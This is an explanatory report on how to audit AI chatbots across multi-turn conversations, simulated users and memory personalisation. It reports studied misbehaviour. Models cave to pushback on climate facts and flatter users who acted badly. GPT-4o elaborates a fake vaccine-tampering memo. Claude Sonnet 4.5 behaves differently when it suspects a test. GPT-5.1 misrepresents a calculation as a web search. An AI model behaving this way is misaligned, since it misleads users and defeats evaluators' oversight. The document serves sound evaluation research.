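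The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% of the time when it was new, so they were about twice as likely to recommend going ahead with an existing plan. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of this recommendation were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. That does not mean it was 7.5 times as likely, because odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of (0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66), or about 4.5. The 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that compares the two framings within each scenario, which tends to give a larger ratio than pooling all the answers.

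A single-turn test suits this question because the two framings differ only in the first message. The result is strong evidence that the framing changes the first recommendation on these dilemmas. It is weaker evidence about policy advice in general, because the 28,800 replies come from only 24 scenarios on four topics, and the hundred versions of each scenario differ by a single number. The choice of chatbot accounted for just 6.2% of the variation, so new dilemmas would have added more than extra chatbots. Questions about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

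The study can't show what happens after the first reply. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that people seeking advice could ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. Many users would do that in a second message, which might or might not remove the preference for the status quo. The announcement also warns that the bias puts progress on climate change at risk, but that partly depends on whether people follow the chatbots' advice, which the study didn't measure.

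Another climate study, by UNESCO and University College London, did send follow-up messages. The researchers first tested leading models on textbook-style climate questions, and the best answered between 88% and 96% correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). They then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting invented evidence. Every model backed down on some answers, and some agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that something other than carbon dioxide is mainly responsible for climate change.

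When a model changed its answer, it did so at the first disagreement about 80% of the time. A quotation in the same article makes it sound as if models gave way in 80% of challenges, which would be a much larger effect. If models abandoned 20% of their correct answers in total, for example, they would abandon only 16% of their correct answers at the first disagreement. Even so, accuracy on single questions overstates how often someone who argues with the assistant will come away with the right answer.

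### From a rate per reply to a rate per conversation

An auditor who has measured a failure rate on single messages might try to calculate the rate for conversations. If each reply has a 2% chance of a serious failure, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 replies is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

This calculation shows that a seemingly small rate can affect a third of long conversations, but it is an unreliable estimate because the replies aren't independent. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, and the user also reacts to it. Conversations also differ, so an assistant may be safe on most subjects and fail repeatedly on one.

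The general formula is

1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_20)

where h_t is the chance of a failure at turn t in a conversation that has had none so far. A single-turn test measures only h_1. In each of these invented cases it would find 2%:

| After the first reply | Conversations of 20 turns with a failure |
|---|---|
| The chance of failure stays at 2% | 33% |
| It rises by 0.2 points with every turn | 55% |
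| It falls to 0.5% and stays there | 11% |
| One conversation in ten has a 20% chance at every turn, and the rest never fail | 10% |

In 20-turn conversations, the average failure rate per reply doesn't determine the share of conversations with a failure. If 2% of all replies fail, that share could range from 2%, if every reply fails in the affected conversations, to 40%, if no conversation has more than one failure.

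The only way to find the rate of failure per conversation is to run whole conversations and count those with a failure. The sample size is the number of conversations, however many replies they contain. If a third of conversations have a failure, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. At the pace of Wang and colleagues' app sessions, 50 messages an hour, 100 conversations would take 40 hours for one assistant.

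An average can also hide when something happens. Kirgis and colleagues simulated a user who drifted into delusional thinking over 20 turns, and scored each reply separately. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help at similar rates overall. But GPT-4o's rate started high, peaked at the fourth turn and then fell, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. An auditor who stopped after five messages would probably have rated GPT-4o better, and one who looked only at the last five would have preferred GPT-5.

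Kirgis and colleagues regard GPT-5's pattern as the better one because they think an assistant should suggest help more often as a user's delusions persist. But suggesting help early could be better, because it may stop a conversation from spiralling and because a person who leaves after six messages never sees GPT-5's later referrals. Deciding between the two patterns would require evidence about when real users leave and when they act on such advice. Each curve comes from only 14 conversations, so the exact positions of the peaks are uncertain.

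Some failures are hard to see in any single reply. In one of these conversations, about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials as a thought experiment. Later it praised the memo for reading like a real internal leak and offered to write a fake official response. A scorer shown only the first offer might have passed it as harmless fiction. The harm came several turns later, when GPT-4o presented the fiction to someone who was starting to believe it.

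### The same task in one message and in several

An auditor has to hold the task constant to find out whether conversation length itself changes behaviour. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, did this by splitting standard test questions into pieces. In one maths problem, a boy preparing for a snowball fight makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The single-turn version gives the model the whole problem at once, while in the multi-turn version the user first asks how long the boy will take to get ready, then supplies one fact per message.

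The correct answer is five hours. A model that answers as soon as it has the figures of 20 an hour and 60 will give three hours, and will then have to abandon that answer when the melting is introduced.

The researchers prepared 600 such tasks of six kinds and ran each ten times per condition on 15 models. The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, which saw all the pieces, chose the one that best fitted the conversation and put it into natural words. A third condition gave the model all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. If cutting up the question had lost information, scores would have dropped there too. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

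| Task | Original question | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models, presenting the pieces as a bulleted list kept about 95% of the original score, while spreading them over several messages reduced it by an average of 39%. This drop is relative to each model's own single-turn score, so a fall from 90 to 55 counts as 39%. If anything, the scoring favoured the multi-message conversations, because the model could try several times and a single correct attempt counted as success.

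Laban and colleagues also tested a version in which the user, after giving the last piece of information, restated all the pieces in one message and the model answered again. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when the conversation began with the same list. The final message contained all the information the model needed, so the earlier turns must have lowered its score. A single-turn test can't measure this kind of recovery from error.

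The paper attributes most of the drop to unreliability rather than lost ability. It defines a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between that and the 10th percentile. Between the original question and the multi-turn version, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, though, a model that succeeds in only two of ten runs has a 90th percentile of 100. A fall from nine successes to three therefore leaves aptitude at 100 and appears only as higher unreliability. The safer conclusion is that the same conversation can end very differently from one run to the next, so auditors need more repeats for conversations than for single questions.

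Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on the original questions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations.

Few people reveal a problem one fact at a time, so the researchers tested whether their results depended on that. They split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two. They believe real conversations cause larger drops, since real users change their minds and leave things out. But their simulated user's job was to reveal pieces, while a real person who noticed a mistake might object at once and correct the model. The 39% loss applies when information arrives late and nobody points out a mistake, and should not be treated as the loss in an average chat.

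The effect persists in newer models. Laban's team retested it on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and still found gaps of roughly 14 to 22 points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared several ways of letting a model look things up in documents, and all of them did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces.

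A developer can use training to close much of the performance gap between single questions and long conversations. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in small open models, then recovered 75% to 100% of it with additional training, though the smallest model lost some single-turn ability. An auditor therefore can't rely on a figure from an older study, because newer versions of an assistant may have had this training.

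Li and colleagues also tested directly whether a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, they repeated the word to match the length of the original replies. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so shortening the history wasn't the cause.

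The average gain of 0.027 is small compared with the gaps they had measured, but removing all the replies also removes the helpful ones. The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some would have improved on any second attempt, since the researchers had picked conversations that failed. They checked for this on one model, Qwen3-14B, and the edits still helped more than running the conversation again. This is experimental evidence that turns aren't independent, and that one or two replies can account for the dependence.

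A ranking from single questions may not hold in conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions that real patients had asked and scored the replies at each step:

| Model | First question | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |

Claude Haiku was 14 points ahead of GPT-4o on first questions but three points behind by the third. The questions also change at each step, so later ones may be harder. Asking each follow-up in a fresh session, with the necessary background included, would show how much of this change comes from the conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) made a similar comparison, measuring models against their own single-turn performance, and found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversation.

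### Scripts, simulated users and people

Somebody or something has to write the user's side of a longer test. The simplest method is a fixed script, such as the series of challenges in the UNESCO study. Every assistant gets the same messages, and an auditor can reuse them a year later. But a script can't adapt if the assistant asks a question. If the assistant asks which tablets the man takes and the script's next line is "Are you sure?", the conversation makes no sense and the assistant loses marks for it. Scripts work best when the next message hardly depends on the reply, as when a user disagrees.

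A simulated user can answer the assistant's questions and hold hundreds of conversations overnight, but each assistant then faces a different conversation, and the result depends partly on the model playing the user. Studies with human participants show how people use an assistant, including what they forget to mention and how they misread its answers. These studies are slow and expensive, and an auditor can't ethically test a chatbot on someone having a psychotic episode.

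| User's side | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Comparing assistants or dates | Can't respond to the assistant |
| Simulated user | Many long conversations; dangerous situations | May not behave like a person |
| Human participants | What users actually get from the assistant | Cost, small samples, ethical limits |

The clearest comparison involving real people concerns medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a response, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

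Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The transcripts showed that people did worse than the models alone because they often left out important details and didn't always pick the right condition when a model suggested it among others.

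The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated ones, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. The simulated participants revealed part of the loss in performance that a direct question misses, but still made the models look far more useful than they were to people. The three models are old now. Newer ones may ask better questions, but an auditor would have to repeat the human study to find out whether that closes the gap.

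A likely reason for the difference is that developers train language models to be clear and cooperative, which makes them poor at playing someone vague. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model to write like the users in WildChat, the public collection of a million conversations. GPT-4o's success rate on maths and coding tasks was 57.4% when this model played the user and 74.6% when an ordinary assistant model did.

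A simulated user can also behave unrealistically. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line. Because the test required 20 turns, it then kept messaging ChatGPT, reporting that it was riding in an ambulance and later that it had arrived at the hospital. GPT-5's replies in those last turns count towards its score, although a real conversation would almost certainly have ended by then. The researchers acknowledge that they hadn't calibrated their simulated user on real conversations.

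An auditor can check a simulated user by giving a few dozen of the same scenarios to human volunteers. Comparing the final scores is essential because Bean and colleagues found the problem there. Comparing message length, how often people ask follow-up questions and when they stop would help explain any difference in scores. For topics too dangerous for volunteers, such as suicidal thoughts, the best available substitute is to ask clinicians whether the conversations look real.

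### Petri and the mental-health audit

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates conversations of this kind with three models. The first, the auditor, gets a written instruction describing a situation to explore. It plays the user, reading each reply and writing the next message. It can also write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The second model, the target, is the one under test, and it sees only its side of the exchange. When the conversation ends, the third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours, so that a person can read the worst transcripts first.

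Rewinding a conversation and retrying from an earlier point is an efficient way to find failures, but the resulting transcripts over-represent them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of failure, an auditor who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a user who has the conversation once has a 5% chance. Petri also normally reaches its targets through APIs, so its results need a separate check against the app.

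Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used Petri to test nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They defined simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or wanting help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each model, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the auditor decided the model had failed.

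The judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they rose as the conversations went on. Replies to mentally healthy simulated users with the same six aims scored lower. The researchers' main argument is that much of the risk comes from behaviour that is usually kind. Reassurance, for example, can keep an anxious person avoiding what they fear, even if no single reassuring reply looks like a mistake.

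The conversations fell into four groups based on how their scores changed over time: the risk stayed low, rose gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A test of only first replies could not distinguish gradual escalation from low risk, or detect recovery.

Part of the rise over time could come from the auditor. It was instructed to plan messages likely to draw out a failure, so the tenth message may have been more extreme than the first, and a model could score worse at the end without having drifted. Sending the late messages on their own in fresh sessions would separate the effect of more extreme messages from drift. The stopping rule reduces the measured rise, because conversations that have already gone wrong don't reach the later turns.

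Those instructions also make this an adversarial test, even though the people it imitates aren't trying to make the assistant fail. Its scores show which vulnerabilities and models deserve attention, but estimating how often someone with depression gets a harmful reply would require simulated users who behave as such people usually do.

In the validation, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. The judge's scores correlated slightly better with an individual clinician's (r = 0.49) than two clinicians' scores did with each other (r = 0.41). The clinicians considered 80% of the exchanges either broadly plausible or genuine-looking and only 1% clearly artificial. However, a plausible exchange can still be rare, and the clinicians didn't compare the simulated users with transcripts of real patients using chatbots.

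The researchers also checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored best because other Claude models were playing the user and the judge. With GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, on a scale where 1 is the lowest possible score and higher scores mean more concerning behaviour. The next best model had scored 3.02 in the original audit, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably does rank first. Its ranking is more reliable than its exact score, because it showed almost no concerning behaviour when Claude models ran the test but clearly showed some when GPT-5 did.

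### When a model recognises the test

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the target model recognised that it was in an audit. This is some evidence that the messages seemed natural, but it is based only on what the models wrote. A model could treat a conversation as a likely test, and behave better because of it, without saying so.

Models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The researchers asked the question directly, so the results don't show how often models detect tests unprompted during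 an ordinary audit.

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 reports that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations run by Anthropic's automated auditor. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that recognising a test can change the result. Outside auditors can't repeat this experiment on a closed model. They can compare conversations where the model voices suspicion with those where it doesn't, but the first group usually contains stranger requests, which could explain a difference by themselves.

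Dramatic scenarios, with implausible coincidences and a user who keeps steering towards disaster, are the most likely to look like tests. Ordinary requests are less likely to. For example, a question about ibuprofen looks the same whether an auditor or a patient sends it, although a hundred such questions in a row from one account would look like a test.

Using real conversations avoids most of the artificiality. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the last reply, and has a new model write that reply. The models showed suspicion of being tested about as rarely as they did in real use. The method also uncovered a fault that nobody had designed a test for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting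 this to the user as a search.

The new model writes only the final reply, so this is a single-turn test at the end of a real conversation. It can show how the new model behaves at turn 15 of a conversation that an older model has already led astray, but not whether the new model would have gone astray itself.

An audit that reuses messages from real conversations has to include the conversation history. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined how requests develop over a conversation and found that in about half of the conversations, some part of the request appeared only in earlier messages. An auditor who sends an assistant only the last message from each chat would often be testing how it handles an incomplete request.

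Outsiders can approximate OpenAI's method with public or donated conversations. Through an API, they can supply the complete history, including the old assistant's replies. In an app, they can only send the user's messages one by one, and the assistant answers each afresh. If its answers differ from the originals, the user's later messages soon stop fitting the conversation. One compromise is to replay only the first two or three real messages, which are the least likely to have this problem, and then switch to a simulated user. The auditor should mark the switch in every transcript to count failures that followed real messages separately from those that followed an invented one.

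## Memory, personalisation and users with a history

Suppose a man who takes blood pressure tablets has used ChatGPT for a year. In that time he has mentioned his kidney trouble, asked for short answers and connected his email. When he asks about ibuprofen, any of this can affect the reply. An auditor who asks the same question from a fresh account gets a baseline that other auditors can reproduce, but it only shows how ChatGPT responds to new users.

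### What an assistant carries into a new chat

Users can ask ChatGPT to save a fact about them as a memory, but it mostly does so unasked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the users had asked for only 4% of them. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests in other words or languages. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to remember sensitive details unless asked.

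Past conversations are a separate source. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced "dreaming", a background process that picks out information to keep from a user's chat history. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. An audit from 2025 may therefore understate how much a user's history matters now.

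ChatGPT applies custom instructions, which users write themselves, to every conversation. OpenAI says remembered information can also be in stored files and connected apps. Other assistants can use data from their makers' other products. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

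Memory systems don't change the model's weights. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes a system that extracts short snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user asks something new, and adds them to the model's input. Information can be lost at any of these steps. If a user mentions kidney trouble and later asks about painkillers, the system may never have saved the kidney trouble, it may not retrieve it, or the model may not use it. An outside auditor could see the same reply in all three cases.

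### What 800 users' accounts answered

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared answers from real users' accounts with answers from the API. (Jennifer Wang led the later comparison of apps and APIs, with Ho and Koyejo among the co-authors.) They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants came equally from four US groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They logged in to their own accounts, pasted 13 prompts into separate new chats, and copied the replies into a survey.

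Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and "companies I might like". Two were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and two asked whether an action was ethically acceptable. The researchers chose these four questions because answers to them already varied through the API.

They sent the same prompts through the API to the models the participants had used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history. They also created three kinds of sock puppet by adding text to the API requests:

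- **History:** a random conversation from WildChat, the public collection of chats.
- **Retrieval:** a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the prompt.
- **Profile:** a one-line description of a person and five facts, such as "I have eight grandchildren."

To measure how varied the recommendations were, they took 100 replies from each group. They counted the different options, calculated how often the five most popular ones appeared, and computed the entropy,

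H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of all recommendations that went to option i. With five recommendations per reply, H is 1.61 if every reply lists the same five options and 6.21 if all 500 recommendations are different.

Replies from users' accounts varied more than replies from the API on all nine questions and all three measures. When asked about companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API runs but 35% of users' sessions, and Patagonia in 91% of API runs but 37% of users' sessions. One MMLU question received all four possible answers from users' accounts.

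The history and retrieval puppets got less varied answers than real users, while the profile puppets tended to get more varied ones. One likely reason is that a profile puppet's description accompanied every question, whereas a real account may contain nothing relevant to a question about, say, a haircut. The profiles also combined traits at random, so a puppet could be both a serving mayor and retired. Puppets whose answers varied as much as real users' could still be unrealistic, because they could get the wrong recommendations.

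The researchers also gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users of the history type and ten of the profile type. With Gemini, all twenty scored below every run without a history. With GPT-4o mini, on 23% of the questions, at least one history-type user gave an answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. But ten more runs without a history would also have produced some new answers, so the histories can't account for the whole 23%.

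### Separating personalisation from other causes

The fall from 93% to 35% combines everything that differs between an API request and a person's own account. It has three parts:

user's session − API = (fresh app account − API) + (user's account with personalisation off − fresh app account) + (personalisation on − personalisation off).

The total difference has three parts. The first is the effect of the interface, which is unrelated to the user and which Wang and colleagues found even with new accounts and memory off. The second comes from the user's plan, location and other settings, along with copying mistakes. Only the third is personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo measured the total but did not test a fresh app account or a session with personalisation off.

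Copying mistakes can't explain most of the fall. The researchers checked 50 links to conversations that ChatGPT participants had submitted. Fifteen didn't work, three led to a different question, four contained earlier conversation and one had the wrong content. If none of the eight faulty conversations among the 35 working links had mentioned Tesla, and errors were as common throughout the study, they would have reduced the share mentioning Tesla from 93% to no lower than 72%.

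The sessions may also have been more personalised than usual. ChatGPT users in the survey were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions. Half of the 1,606 people who started didn't finish, some because they were reluctant to log in, so those who remained may have been keener users with longer histories. The prompt "Companies I might like" also calls for a personal answer, so variety there is often a sign that the product is working, whereas variety in answers about the safe dose of a painkiller would be more worrying.

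Each participant also asked each question only once, so differences between accounts are mixed with variation between runs. Asking twice would separate them. If 35% of replies name Tesla, two replies to different users will match, either both naming it or both omitting it, 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. If two replies to the same user also match 54.5% of the time, the account doesn't affect whether Tesla appears. If they match 90% of the time, most of the variation comes from the accounts.

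A stronger design would have each participant ask every question twice with personalisation on and twice with it off, in random order. The participant's plan, location and app would then stay the same across the comparison.

### Adding a memory on purpose

To find out which part of a user's history affects a model's answers, researchers usually bypass the app and write the history directly into the model's input. *ConMem* (2026) tests one memory at a time. The model answers a question with and without the memory, and a judge decides whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. This isolates each memory's effect well, but it doesn't show whether a real product would have saved or retrieved that memory.

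Cahyono (2026) used this approach in *Remembered as Brief* to test whether a harmless preference can remove a safety warning. He wrote a list of remembered facts into the system prompt and asked five models about 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical points a good answer needed to include. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing a critical point for every model, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

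These users wanted short answers, but a short answer can still include a warning. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word reply. It answered only "Under an eave or awning" when a web page had planted a stronger preference for brevity in its memory.

A test from a fresh account would miss this problem, and an average over all users could hide it. If a tenth of users had the stored preference for short answers, Gemini's overall rate of incomplete answers would rise only from 16% to about 21%, while the rate for those users would be 64%. Auditors should therefore report separate results for users with a particular kind of stored memory.

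Jain and colleagues tested whether a user's history makes models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts in which the user had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

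| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the researchers suggest may have mattered more than the profile's information. Llama's result is less reliable because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations that made the model produce nonsense. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated synthetic conversations, so some of its increase may come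 from long input of any kind.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, included controls that help separate these explanations. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented people and measured how often a model went along with a claim it should have challenged. Putting the matching person's profile directly before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from adding just any profile.

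Conversation history had a smaller effect. Long conversations containing personal details raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversations were somebody else's, while a long conversation about maths and science lowered it by 1.5 points. When the maths and science conversation came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above the baseline. An auditor who simulates memory therefore has to decide where to put it, and companies don't publish where their products put it.

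The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, since real memories may be sparse or wrong. The results don't estimate how often personalised assistants are sycophantic in ordinary use.

Changes in the answers also don't show how people respond to them. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a randomised trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a survey, and a control group's received neither. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, and personalisation didn't significantly change this. It also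 didn't make them accept impossible suggestions more often.

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The group with session summaries had no earlier sessions to summarise yet, so its chatbot differed from the control only in its instructions, which included guidance on how to personalise. A study of memory therefore needs a control group whose model gets the same instructions with an empty memory. Otherwise researchers may mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of the user's history.

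### Seeding a real account

To test the product's own memory, an auditor can seed an account by holding conversations that give it a history, then ask the test questions, but the product determines what is saved. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give two new ChatGPT accounts opposite political views. They repeated statements such as "I support DEI programs" up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved none of them. It began saving views only when they discussed their reasons with it. On one account, ChatGPT took eight messages to save a view on abortion, then saved support for diversity programmes at the first mention. On the other, 11 messages supporting gun rights produced no memory.

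The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers differed in line with the personas' views, with more mentions of "economy" for the conservative persona and "democracy" for the liberal one. They also compared saved memories with custom instructions, but the two differed in content. The custom instruction was only a statement that abortion should be legal, while the saved memory was a paragraph of arguments. Each persona's memory was tested on only one account, so an unrelated difference between accounts could also have affected the result. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* planned 80 accounts for each of its 14 personas, which protects much better against this.

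Jarin and colleagues seeded accounts on a larger scale, giving each invented person about 83 attributes spread over roughly 13 conversations. The conversations covered ordinary tasks, contained typing errors, and included no request to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left the saved memories in place. ChatGPT's memory page showed 40% of the attributes, but direct questions revealed 71% at least once. Gemini and Copilot displayed none, yet revealed 30% and 35% when asked, so an auditor can't conclude from an empty memory page that seeding has failed.

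Assistants don't use a stored fact in every answer. ChatGPT revealed the stored fact in only 35% of its replies to direct questions. Auditors should therefore repeat each test question on an account seeded with a fact, and record both whether the fact changed the answer and whether the assistant can recall it. They should ask the recall question last, because it reminds the assistant of the fact.

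Using a new account for each persona is safer than clearing an old one, because the assistant may still draw on deleted information. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. ChatGPT still gave the right attribute in 27% of replies and Copilot in 24%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Unusual details are hard to guess, but some correct answers about diet or family could be lucky. Asking the same questions on an account that was never given those details would show how many. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to propagate and that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it.

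Test questions become part of the account's history. After ten questions about medicines, an account seeded as a healthy student may look like a patient's. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking only a few questions per account and varying their order between accounts.

### Choosing between four designs

Studies that sound alike may have tested quite different things, depending on whether they used a product's own memory or an imitation:

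| Study | Source of the history | Memory tested | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ho and Koyejo | Real users; public chats and invented profiles for the puppets | Deployed for users; simulated for puppets | Answers |
| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Invented people | Deployed | Answers |
| Jarin and colleagues | Invented people | Deployed | Facts retained |
| Jain and colleagues | Real students | Simulated | Answers |
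| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Invented people | Simulated | Answers |
| Cahyono | Invented people | Simulated | Answers |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Real participants | Simulated | Users' attitudes and behaviour |

The best evidence that a particular memory causes a particular failure comes from simulated memory. Nobody has yet shown that the failures appear at similar rates in the apps. To find out, an auditor can choose among four designs, or combine them:

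| Design | Realism | Control | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh accounts | Real product, new users only | High | No real person's data | Low |
| Seeded accounts | Real product, invented history | Medium; the product decides what to store | No real person's data | Weeks of conversations; blocked accounts |
| Donated conversations | Real history and past answers | Low, unless the auditor replays them through an API | Greatest exposure | Recruitment and removal of personal details |
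| Recruited users | Real product and real history | Low, but better if each user tests memory on and off | Answers may reveal personal facts | Payments and dropouts |

Seeding takes more time than money. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours over two months to collect data for two invented people on five assistants. They had to leave out Grok because it detected their automation, and Mistral's assistant because its free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day.

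Donated conversations show what people tell an assistant and what it stores. Participants in a study by Dash and colleagues used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT data, then donated it. But they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use to take part, and 73% were men, so they don't represent users in general. Donors also can't consent on behalf of the friends and relatives they have written about. And a donated chat includes only the answer the assistant gave at the time, so auditors can't tell from it what the assistant would have said without its memory.

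Of the four methods, only recruiting users lets an auditor put a new question to the current product with a real user history. Long studies are expensive. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues paid, the 992 participants who finished cost roughly $55,000. A single survey is much cheaper and doesn't require participants to share their chats. Wang, Ho and Koyejo made sharing the memory log optional and offered 40 cents for it.

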